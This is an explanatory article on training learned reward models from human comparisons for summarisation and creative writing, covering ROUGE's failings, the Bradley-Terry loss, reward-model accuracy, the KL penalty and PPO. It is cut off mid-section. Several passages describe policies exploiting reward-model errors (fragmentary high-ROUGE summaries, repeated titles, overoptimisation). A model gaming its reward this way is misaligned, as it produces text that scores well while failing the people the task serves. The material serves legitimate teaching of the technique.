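# Learned reward models from human preferences for tasks without automatic evaluation

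## Why do summarisation and writing need a learned reward?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores text by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers show people pairs of texts, record which text they choose from each pair, and train the model to predict those choices. They then use its scores to train a separate language model by reinforcement learning. The language model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the language model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more probable. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

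Many tasks don't need a learned reward because their outputs can be checked automatically. A programmer who wants a function that sorts a list can write a unit test, a short program that runs the function and checks its output. A maths problem with a known answer is just as easy to mark. In *LitBench*, a benchmark for judging creative writing, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) credit the rapid progress in maths and coding to reinforcement learning that uses such checks as the reward.

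Summarising an article and writing a story are non-verifiable tasks, meaning that no program can mark the result right or wrong. One prompt in the LitBench data asks for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist ending. A program can count the words, but it cannot tell whether the twist works, and many different stories would satisfy the prompt. Judgements of quality are still not arbitrary. Fein and colleagues cite older findings in psychology that expert readers largely agree when they rank stories and poems. Summaries are somewhat easier to check than stories because a reader can check whether each statement appears in the source, but deciding which statements belong in the summary still takes judgement.

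Before researchers used learned rewards for summaries, they relied on two cheaper methods. They trained models to imitate human-written summaries, or used a program to measure how closely a model's summary resembled a human-written one. Both produced usable systems, but both have faults that more computing power does not remove.

### Imitating human-written examples

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. To make it summarise, developers continue the training on a smaller set of articles paired with human-written summaries. This second stage is supervised fine-tuning, and the model that comes out of it is the supervised baseline, the standard against which researchers measure later methods. For an article $x$ and a human-written summary $y^*$ of $n$ tokens, the training minimises

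$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

The model predicts each word of the human's summary from the article and the summary's preceding words, and the loss is small if the model gave a high probability to the word the human wrote.

The loss formula contains only the probability of the human's word. Suppose the human summary reads "The minister resigned on Tuesday". At the second word after "The", the model gives "resigned" a probability of 0.7 and "quit" 0.3. At the last word, it gives "Tuesday" 0.7 and "Friday" 0.3. The loss is about 0.36 at both positions, although "quit" is a harmless synonym and "Friday" is an invented fact. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, name this as one cause of the mismatch between what supervised fine-tuning optimises and what people want from a summary.

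Another problem they name is that the training pushes the model to imitate every example in the data, including the poor ones. CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles, uses the "highlights" from the news sites as its reference summaries. Labellers (people the researchers paid to judge texts) gave these references an average of 5.54 out of 7, lower than the 6.23 they gave to the first three sentences copied from the article. Length accounts for much of the gap, because the copied sentences were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for length.

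Stiennon and colleagues checked for labeller error by examining the 20 judgements, in a sample of 143, where the copied sentences had beaten the reference by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. This is probably because journalists wrote many of the highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that imitated this data perfectly would do no better than a program that copies the top of the article, and it would also learn to add information that the article does not contain.

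Careful selection of examples helps. For their own experiments, the same researchers started with roughly 3 million Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster and cut them down to 123,169, partly to remove poor summaries. But even if every summary in the data were excellent, the first fault would remain, because the loss would still be the same for "quit" and "Friday".

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) describes two more difficulties. The first, called exposure bias, is that the model continues human-written text during training but its own text in use, so early mistakes lead to more mistakes. The second is that an article has many valid summaries, with different wording and sentence order, but the likelihood formula scores the model only on the one in the data.

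### Scoring summaries by word overlap

An alternative is to let the model write a whole summary, score it, and use reinforcement learning to raise the score. For years the usual score was ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). It counts the units of text that a machine's summary shares with one or more human-written reference summaries. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

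Such a count can miss a sentence's meaning. If the reference is "the dog bit the postman", the sentence "the postman bit the dog" gets full marks for ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference's words that reappear. It also contains three of the reference's four pairs of adjacent words. "A dog attacked a mail carrier" has the right meaning but contains only one of the reference's five words.

Paulus and colleagues used reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward on the CNN/DailyMail articles, because ordinary training cannot directly maximise a word-overlap score. They compared three versions of their model on 100 articles, with five crowd-workers rating each summary on two scales from 1 to 10.

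| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score wrote the least readable summaries. One of them, about a Formula One race, scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1 despite trailing off into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." The supervised model's summary of the same article scored 41.58 and consisted mostly of whole sentences, although it included an apparently invented trip to Azerbaijan for one of the drivers. Using ROUGE alone as the reward was harmful, but the bottom row of the table shows that it helped when the researchers kept the imitation objective alongside it, which kept the writing coherent.

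*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) explains why ROUGE, despite its long record, works badly as a reward. Averaged over many articles, ROUGE scores rank summarisation systems fairly reliably, but reinforcement learning depends on the score of each individual summary. To test ROUGE at that level, Böhm and colleagues used human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with five raters per summary. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the human ratings was 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE. About 60% of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good according to the raters.

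ROUGE becomes less informative as summaries improve. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries from the same model and checked how often labellers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score. They did so about 57% of the time for pairs from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for pairs from the model optimised with human feedback. Some of that drop occurred because the optimised model's summaries were harder to tell apart. Labellers agreed with one another on about 71% of pairs from the larger supervised model and about 60% of pairs from the optimised one. But this cannot explain the whole drop, because the learned reward model still predicted the labeller's choice on 62% of the optimised model's pairs. Even summary length alone predicted it on 56%.

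The same study also tested ROUGE as an optimisation target. The researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a supervised model, kept the one with the highest score, and asked labellers how it compared with the human-written summary. This procedure, called best-of-n, optimises a score without further training. With ROUGE as the score, quality peaked early, and at a much lower level than with any of the learned reward models they tried. Learned rewards also stop improving summaries when optimised far enough, but they could be optimised considerably further than ROUGE.

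Böhm and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward by training an existing summarisation system once with ROUGE and once with a reward learned from human ratings. The version with the learned reward had lower ROUGE scores (39.2 against 40.9 on ROUGE-1) but higher human ratings (2.20 against 1.75 on a three-point scale). The test covered only 20 articles and three raters, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction fits everything else in this line of work.

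Researchers tried several other formulas for the reward, and Böhm and colleagues describe two of them. One rewards summaries that let a reader fill in missing words in questions about the article. People could answer the questions using summaries from a model trained with this reward, but they did not rate those summaries above the best supervised system's. The other rewards summaries that use words absent from the article, and it led to lower human ratings than the leading systems received. Each formula rewards a feature that good summaries tend to have, but a model can produce that feature without writing a good summary.

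The case against word overlap is even stronger for stories. A news summary has to mention certain people and events, so it can reasonably be expected to overlap somewhat with a reference, while two excellent stories written for the same prompt may share almost nothing. Fein and colleagues therefore regard ROUGE and BLEU, a similar measure from machine translation, as poorly suited to open-ended writing.

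### Learning the reward from people

The learned-reward method replaces the formula with people's choices. Developers sample texts for the same prompt and ask labellers which of two is better, a judgement called a comparison. They then train the reward model, typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so that the text people preferred tends to receive the higher number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy, the language model that writes the text, so that its texts score well. Optimising the score without restriction can make the policy produce strange text, so developers subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. They estimate it by sampling texts from the policy, dividing each text's probability under the policy by its probability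 under the starting model, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result, measured in nats, is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of output and keeps its texts similar to those on which the reward model was trained. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's texts and repeat the process.

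In principle, this arrangement fixes the faults described above. A labeller can ignore "quit" and reject a summary because of "Friday". Poor summaries in the data become useful, since training the reward model requires examples of what people reject. Once trained, the reward model can score a summary of any article without a human-written reference.

Researchers applied the method to video games and simulated robots before they applied it to language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which showed the better behaviour. The researchers used the answers to 900 such questions, given in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. There was no obvious formula for a good backflip, and a person can hardly demonstrate one with a robot's body,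 but people can recognise one. People can also recognise a good summary without a formula, and they can write one themselves, though this takes time and skill.

Two groups learned rewards for summaries in 2019. Böhm and colleagues used the 2,500 rated summaries already mentioned. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used GPT-2, a large pretrained language model from OpenAI. They found that 5,000 comparisons were enough for simple style tasks, such as continuing a passage in a cheerful tone. For summaries they used 60,000. Labellers liked the summaries, but the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences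 as a shortcut.

Stiennon and colleagues set out to fix this in 2020. They used larger models, with policies of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and collected comparisons in large batches. They also trained their labellers closely and checked how often the labellers agreed with them. Labellers preferred the resulting policies' summaries to those of much larger supervised models, and the researchers released 64,832 comparisons. In 2026 Fein and colleagues described RLHF as the dominant approach in non-verifiable domains, although by then many developers were using language models for some of the judging to save money.

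## How do human comparisons become a reward score?

A reward model learns only from the pairs of texts that labellers see, so developers must first choose which texts to pair. For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the policy they were training, the supervised model it had started from, the poster's own reference summary and various baselines. They did not plan the mix systematically and think a simpler scheme would probably have worked too. By their published label counts, about 44% of the comparisons paired a reference summary with a model's summary, and about 30% paired two summaries from supervised models. Roughly 23% included a summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, and in more than half of those, both summaries came from the same policy.

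The researchers collected the data in rounds. They trained the first reward model on 10,790 comparisons, all involving summaries from one early supervised model. They then used it to produce better summaries, sent those to the labellers, and trained the next reward model on everything collected so far. The later rounds matter because a reward model has to score the texts of an improving policy, and those texts don't exist when the work begins. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls comparisons of the current model's own texts "on-policy" data. Models write differently, so comparisons from a closely related model are a better guide to the texts the reward model will have to score.

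### Why pairs, and what they cost

Comparisons avoid the inconsistency of marking each summary out of ten, where one person's seven may be another's five and a labeller may become stricter over an afternoon. When the same person chooses between two texts for the same prompt, their strictness affects both equally, so it doesn't change which one they prefer. Choosing is also easier than marking, because the labeller only has to decide which text is better.

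Stiennon's labellers first wrote down what they took each of two summaries to mean without seeing the post, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed with the post in mind. Then they compared the summaries and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. The reward model's training formula uses only which summary they preferred. This is common practice. Lambert describes an early Anthropic project that also reduced the answers to a binary choice, from an eight-point scale with no midpoint and so no ties.

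That reduction discards information about how much better the preferred text was. *ResponseRank* (2025), which tries to recover it, uses MultiPref, an open dataset of 10,461 pairs of model answers. Four people judged each pair and recorded whether their preference was clear or slight. With very long texts removed, about 26% of the judgements were ties, which the usual training ignores. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than confident ones, but that leaving them out made it worse.

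Stiennon and colleagues do not give a total price for their final dataset of 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labelling, paid by the hour, and a good deal of the researchers' time. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a comparison costs about $1.30 in labour. This is the low end of a range they calculated from an earlier crowdwork project, which had paid at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. At that price, Stiennon's dataset would cost about $84,000 to replicate. Commercial purchases can be much larger. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects buyers to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

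Language models can judge pairs much more cheaply than people can. Banerjee and colleagues had one model write pairs of summaries and another choose between them, at about two cents a pair, and then compared synthetic and human data at equal budgets. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B using $13,000 of human comparisons, its summaries beat the preferred summaries in the test data 59% of the time. The best result with synthetic pairs was 72%, on a budget of $1,000 or less.

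This is good evidence that cheap data can be very useful, but it does not show that human judgement is less useful. The human comparisons were Stiennon's, so they covered summaries by Reddit users and 2020 models, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic summaries. Training began by imitating the preferred summaries, so better-written ones would have helped regardless of who judged them. The win rates were based on another language model's judgements. The experiment also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

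### What is openly available

Teams that can't pay for their own comparisons could choose from several large public collections by 2026. Stiennon's is still the standard set for summaries. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data covers conversations with an assistant. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 covers general, scientific and multilingual tasks, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses it partly because professional annotators wrote out their reasons for each judgement. Lambert calls the HelpSteer series the largest recent release of human preferences, but adds that no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

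Some datasets record preferences in other forms. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares two datasets in which people judged answers to their own prompts. In PRISM, they rated each answer from 1 to 100, which ranks all the answers and gives the margin between any two. In Community Alignment, they picked the best of four answers, which leaves the order of the other three unknown.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses votes on Reddit comments instead of labellers, inferring 385,000 preferences from them, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). If a comment was posted later than another but ended with a higher score, it counts as the preferred one. The timing rule guards against the advantage of early comments, which have longer to collect votes. Votes are plentiful, but unlike a labeller, a voter may never have read the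 losing comment.

### From choices to a score

The comparisons say which text won, and the reward model has to turn them into a number for each text. The usual link between the two is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every text $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a person picks $i$ over $j$ is the first text's share of their combined strength:

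$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A text of strength 3 therefore beats a text of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so developers treat its output $r_i$ as the logarithm of the strength and write $p_i = e^{r_i}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

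Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum. With the sign reversed, so that smaller is better, the loss for one comparison is

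$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the text the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset.

Suppose a reward model gives 1.4 to a summary with the correct date and 0.4 to one with the wrong date. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the correct summary 73% of the time. If the labeller does, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeller picks the other summary, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31.

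| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring text | Loss if the labeller agrees | Loss if the labeller disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The size of each correction depends on how wrong the model's prediction was. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the option the labeller did not choose, which in the example is 0.27 if the labeller agrees with the model and 0.73 if not. Comparisons that the model already predicts well therefore hardly change it.

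The formula also allows for disagreement among people. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer one summary, the average loss is lowest when the gap is 1, because the predicted share then matches the real one. The loss at that point is still about 0.58, and no reward model could reduce it further. For most pairs, Stiennon and colleagues collected only one judgement, which cannot show a split. Their model could still learn from many similar pairs that a certain kind of difference wins about three times in four.

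### What a single number leaves out

Bradley and Terry's model gives each text for a prompt a single score. If A scores 1 point above B, and B scores 1 point above C, then A scores 2 points above C, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time. People's actual choices may not fit this pattern. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from the same textbook as Lambert's chapter, traces the idea of a single score to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The lecture argues that human preferences in RLHF satisfy essentially none of these axioms, because they drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and combine several qualities in one verdict.

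A single reward score does not record why labellers preferred one summary to another. Stiennon's instructions asked labellers to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post, along with the summary's clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, giving more weight to the qualities at the top of the list. In one post, a bride was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. The first summary covered more of her worries but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The second was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. A score gap of about 0.29 fits this vote best. That gap correctly makes the summaries nearly equal, but it does not record that the first is inaccurate and the second leaves out more of her worries.

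### Building and training the model

Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from the supervised summariser. A language model of this type computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token and normally uses it to predict the next token. To get a score instead, developers add a small linear layer, called the scalar head, which multiplies each number in one hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, they usually use the hidden state at the last token. The model processes text from left to right, so only at the last token has it processed the prompt and the whole answer.

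The head starts with random weights, while the rest of the network starts with the weights learned from pretraining and from the human-written summaries. During training, the model scores the two summaries in a pair separately, and the loss adjusts the model according to the gap between the two scores. Stiennon and colleagues found that the head's random starting weights and the order of the data both affected the result, so they trained between three and ten versions and kept the one that did best on comparisons set aside for this purpose. They went through the data only once. A large network can memorise individual labels, including incorrect ones, if it sees them repeatedly.

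Finally, they shifted all the scores by a constant so that the human reference summaries averaged zero. A summary that scores 1 should then beat a reference that scores zero on the same post 73% of the time. The shift makes the scores easier to read and doesn't change any predicted preference.

### What comparisons cannot determine

The loss is also unaffected by shifts that differ from post to post. Adding 5 to every score for one post and subtracting 2 from every score for another leaves the gaps within each post unchanged, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish the original scores from the altered ones. A summary that scores 2 for one post is therefore not necessarily better than a summary that scores 1 for another. Setting the average score of the reference summaries to zero does not solve this, because it fixes one constant for the whole dataset and leaves each post's offset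 undetermined.

For training a policy, this particular ambiguity is harmless in principle. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a known formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt multiplies all of that prompt's terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

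The size of the gaps between scores does matter. Suppose two reward models rank every pair of summaries identically, but the second gives scores twice as large. Take two summaries that the starting model writes equally often, with $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 1 under the first reward model. The best policy under that model writes the higher-scoring summary 2.7 times as often as the other. Under the second model, the gap is 2 and the ratio is 7.4, the same as if the penalty had been halved. The training loss differs between the two models because the first predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring summary and the second predicts 88%. Accuracy, the usual measure, is the same for both because it depends only on whether the preferred text got the higher score.

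Lamparth and colleagues point out another gap in the data that more comparisons of the same kind would not close. If the preferred summaries in a dataset tend to be both more complete and longer, the comparisons may not show which quality people wanted. Several reward functions can then fit the labels equally well but give different scores to a summary that is long but has little content.

### How accurate is the score?

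Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. At Banerjee's price, doubling the dataset would cost about $84,000 more and raise accuracy by only about one percentage point.

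The largest reward models had little room to improve, because labellers often disagree. On pairs from the larger supervised model, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model predicted a labeller's choice 69.7% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. In a stricter test, using pairs from the smaller supervised model, the reward model matched a researcher's choice 78% of the time, about as often as a single labeller did, but less often than the majority vote of several labellers, which matched the researcher's choice 84% of the time.

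The researchers also tested what the reward model responds to, which average accuracy does not show, by building pairs of summaries that differed in one known way. They asked labellers to improve existing summaries with minimal edits. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, and other people, who did not know which version had been edited, preferred it in 84.1%. Some edits changed a single word. When a labeller corrected "don't" to "still" in a summary about the writer liking a girl, the score rose by 0.64. The model also made mistakes, such as lowering the score by 0.64 when a labeller changed "friend" to "phone" in a summary that said the writer of a post about a smashed phone had lost "a good friend".

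In another test, the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person did each thing. The larger model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. The study's appendix gives slightly different figures for both tests (83.7% against 85.6% for the edits, and 97.4% for the roles) and adds several more. The table below includes some of these figures and shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the text the researchers considered better.

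| Better text | Worse text | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same summary with roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences in random order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Title of the post | The same title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

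The smaller model rewarded a pointless request for advice at the end of a story, probably because most of the training posts were about relationships and many asked for advice. The larger model mostly avoided this error but did much worse at rejecting a repeated title, where it was not far above chance. Labellers had rarely, if ever, had to reject a repeated title, because the summarisers did not produce them. Both models also favoured longer summaries. A reward model can thus be sensitive to who did what to whom and still give a high score to text that no person would write.

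### How developers train and test reward models now

The basic method has changed little since 2020. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) still trained their reward models with a scalar head and Bradley and Terry's loss, but started from newer language models of up to 70 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. They found that the choice of starting model mattered a great deal. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model with strong maths skills, judged maths answers better than reward models ten times their size. Training on two public collections of preferences together worked better than training on either alone. The rule of a single pass through the data also proved less firm, since eight of their 18 best models had gone through it twice.

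Training sets are often mixtures of public data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for instance, uses 130,000 samples, about twice as many as Stiennon's. They come mainly from Skywork Reward Preference 80K, which combines filtered data on chat, safety, maths and code, and UltraFeedback, in which a language model supplied the ratings.

Developers need a way to compare reward models without training a policy on each. RewardBench, from 2024, became the most widely used test. It shows a reward model one good and one bad answer to each prompt and counts how often the good answer scores higher. Its successor, by Malik and colleagues, is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users, and usually one correct answer among four, so random guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. It covers factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on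 topic, and ties. Ties questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", check that a reward model scores all the right answers above all the wrong ones without strongly favouring one right answer. In mid-2025 the best model scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original test.

These scores are weak evidence of taste in writing. Malik and colleagues chose questions with defensible right answers because they consider people's preferences too subjective a target. The area closest to writing tests whether answers stay on topic, but the bad answers there respond to a slightly different prompt, so a model can reject them without judging style. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists several other general benchmarks that do use human preferences, including HelpSteer3, which relies on majority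 votes, and PPE, which combines checkable answers with single human judgements.

Whether a high benchmark score leads to better output depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of the chosen answers, at 0.87, although most tasks were checkable ones such as maths and programming. They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but beyond a moderate score the policies were about equally good. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, though, because they had been built on a different language model from the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model and apply it to their own policy's base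 model.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, found a weaker link between benchmark scores and results, even for choosing among answers. Its benchmark had a rank correlation with the results of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, and the two older benchmarks it examined correlated less well with both. Part of the reason is that most benchmarks check only the order of a reward model's scores, while reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gaps between them.

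## How does reinforcement learning use the score?

A reward model only scores summaries, so developers use its scores to train another model, the policy, to write them. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues started the policy as a copy of their supervised summariser. It wrote a million summaries during training, and they updated it after each batch.

### One training step

Each step begins with a prompt, in this case a Reddit post. The post doesn't need a good human-written summary, so Stiennon and colleagues could use 287,790 posts for this stage, more than twice as many as they used for imitation.

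The policy writes a summary one token at a time, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Once the summary is complete, the reward model gives it a single score, with no separate marks for words or sentences. The training program then subtracts the KL penalty, which leaves the total reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

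Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$. The fraction compares the summary's probability under the policy, $\pi$, with its probability under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the reward model gives a summary a score of 1.4, and the policy is now 55 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The logarithm of 55 is about 4. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the penalty would be 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and the total reward 1.2. If the policy had become less likely to write the summary, the logarithm would be negative and the penalty would become a small bonus.

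Finally, the program updates the policy. It makes the summary's tokens more probable if the total reward was higher than expected for that post, and less probable if it was lower. Ordinary training cannot do this, because it relies on calculating how a small change in the network's weights would change the score. Such a change shifts the probabilities smoothly, but the text consists of separate tokens and can only jump from one word to another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason developers usually use reinforcement learning.

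### Why subtract a penalty?

Without a penalty, the best possible policy would always write the single highest-scoring summary of each post. The penalty lowers the reward for such certainty, so training favors a policy that keeps producing different summaries, some of which may score better.

The penalty also keeps the policy's texts close to those in the reward model's training data. For example, Stiennon's larger reward model often failed to reject repeated titles. Suppose the starting model would write one with probability $e^{-60}$, and the policy has learned to write it half the time. The logarithm of the ratio is then about 59, and with $\beta$ at 0.05 the penalty is about 3 points, enough to cancel a score of 2. The reward model's error remains, but the penalty removes the gain from exploiting it. This doesn't guarantee protection against overoptimisation, the stage at which the score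 still rises while the quality of the texts falls.

### The policy that training aims for

Averaged over the policy's own texts, the logarithm in the reward formula is the KL divergence. For a given post, training therefore tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ means the average over texts that the policy writes. The exact solution is the formula that Lamparth and colleagues use for the best policy, and it follows in a few steps. Combining the two terms gives

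$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The bottom of the fraction is not a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1 over all possible texts. If $Z(x)$ is their sum, dividing by it produces one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

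$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The policy does not affect the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward.

For example, suppose a post has only three possible summaries, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The starting model is most likely to write A, the worst of them.

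| | Reward | Starting model | Ideal policy, $\beta = 1$ | Ideal policy, $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Probability of B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Probability of C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| KL divergence in nats | | 0 | 0.32 | 1.47 |

With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers for A, B and C are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the probabilities in the table. B becomes slightly less probable even though its reward is above the starting average, because C gains so much.

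The ideal policy's objective is a reward of 1.35 minus a penalty of 0.32, or 1.03. A policy that always wrote C would get a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, leaving 0.39, which is worse than the 0.70 from not training at all. With $\beta = 0.25$, the penalty is weighted so lightly that the ideal policy writes C about 97% of the time.

Nobody can calculate this solution directly for real summaries, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{225}$ sequences of 48 tokens, the maximum length in Stiennon's task. Reinforcement learning instead samples texts and adjusts the network in small steps toward the ideal policy, though it may not reach it.

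### Proximal policy optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues updated their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of texts from the current policy and updating the policy in several passes over that batch. Stiennon and colleagues used four passes per batch.

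The direction of an update depends on whether the reward was higher or lower than expected. A total reward of 1.2 is good if the policy usually gets 0.5 on that post, but poor if it usually gets 2. PPO estimates the expected reward with a value function, a second network that predicts the final reward from the post and the part of the summary written so far. The advantage, $A$, is the total reward minus this estimate. The update raises a token's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if negative.

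Going through a batch repeatedly saves on sampling, but after the first update the texts come from a policy that is already slightly out of date. PPO therefore limits how much any one batch can change the policy. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the text, and then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

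The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the token is 20% more probable than before, so raising its probability further gains nothing. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops rising once the token is 20% less probable.

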